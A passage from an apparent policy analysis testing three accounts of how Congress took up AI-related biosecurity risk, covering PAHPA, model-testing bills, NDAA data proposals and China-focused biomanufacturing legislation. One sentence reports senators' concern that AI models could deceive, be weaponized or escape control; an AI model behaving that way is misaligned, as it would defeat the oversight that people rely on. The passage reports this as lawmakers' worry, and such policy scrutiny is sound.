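The first account, that the established health and biodefense committees absorbed AI into their existing work, describes July 2023 well. Markey presented the issue as one of understanding "the impacts of artificial intelligence on our health", according to MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI-Created Biosecurity Threats*. Within days, the Senate HELP Committee had put an AI study into its preparedness bill.

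HELP lost the lead. After that bill died, the committee received only the revived strategy bill, which has not advanced. House Energy and Commerce held a hearing but produced no legislation from it. The health committees took up the issue early but made little progress. The long dispute over PAHPA may have contributed by stalling the bill where an AI study would have fit most naturally.

The second account is that members focused on AI brought biology into Congress. A simple version of this doesn't fit the timing, because Eshoo's letter came first and HELP approved its AI study five days before Amodei's warning at the Judiciary hearing. Eshoo's place in the AI caucus supports the account somewhat, but she was tied just as closely to health policy.

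AI-focused members became more important later, when they wrote bills to test models. The count includes two such bills in each Congress, but adding the FRONTIER Act and Lieu's bill would double the total for the second Congress to four. Whether the number rose therefore depends on whether a general AI bill counts as a bill about biology. The fall in health planning bills, from three to one, is easier to defend.

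According to the third account, the defense and commerce committees took up AI and biology as part of competition with China. This account best explains the commission's data proposals and their progress through the NDAA. It also fits how the House Science Committee promoted its screening bill. In a summary, the committee cited advances in AI and synthetic biology, while Babin linked national security and economic competitiveness in a statement on the bill's passage.

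The account fits the bills on testing AI models less well. Hawley and Blumenthal were worried about deception, weaponization and loss of control, and their bill went to Commerce because it regulated technology. Romney and his cosponsors emphasized national security, including risks from terrorists and accidents as well as China. A referral to Commerce therefore does not mean senators regarded the issue as an economic race.

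Members outside the defense and technology committees also raise competition with China. In August 2026, Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell of House Energy and Commerce introduced a bill to expand American biomanufacturing, the use of biology to make products on an industrial scale. The bill would put a senior Commerce Department official in charge and assess American reliance on China, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Direct Secretary of Commerce* (2026). The published description does not mention AI or biological weapons, which shows that members can promote biotechnology as a contest with China without addressing whether AI makes it more dangerous.
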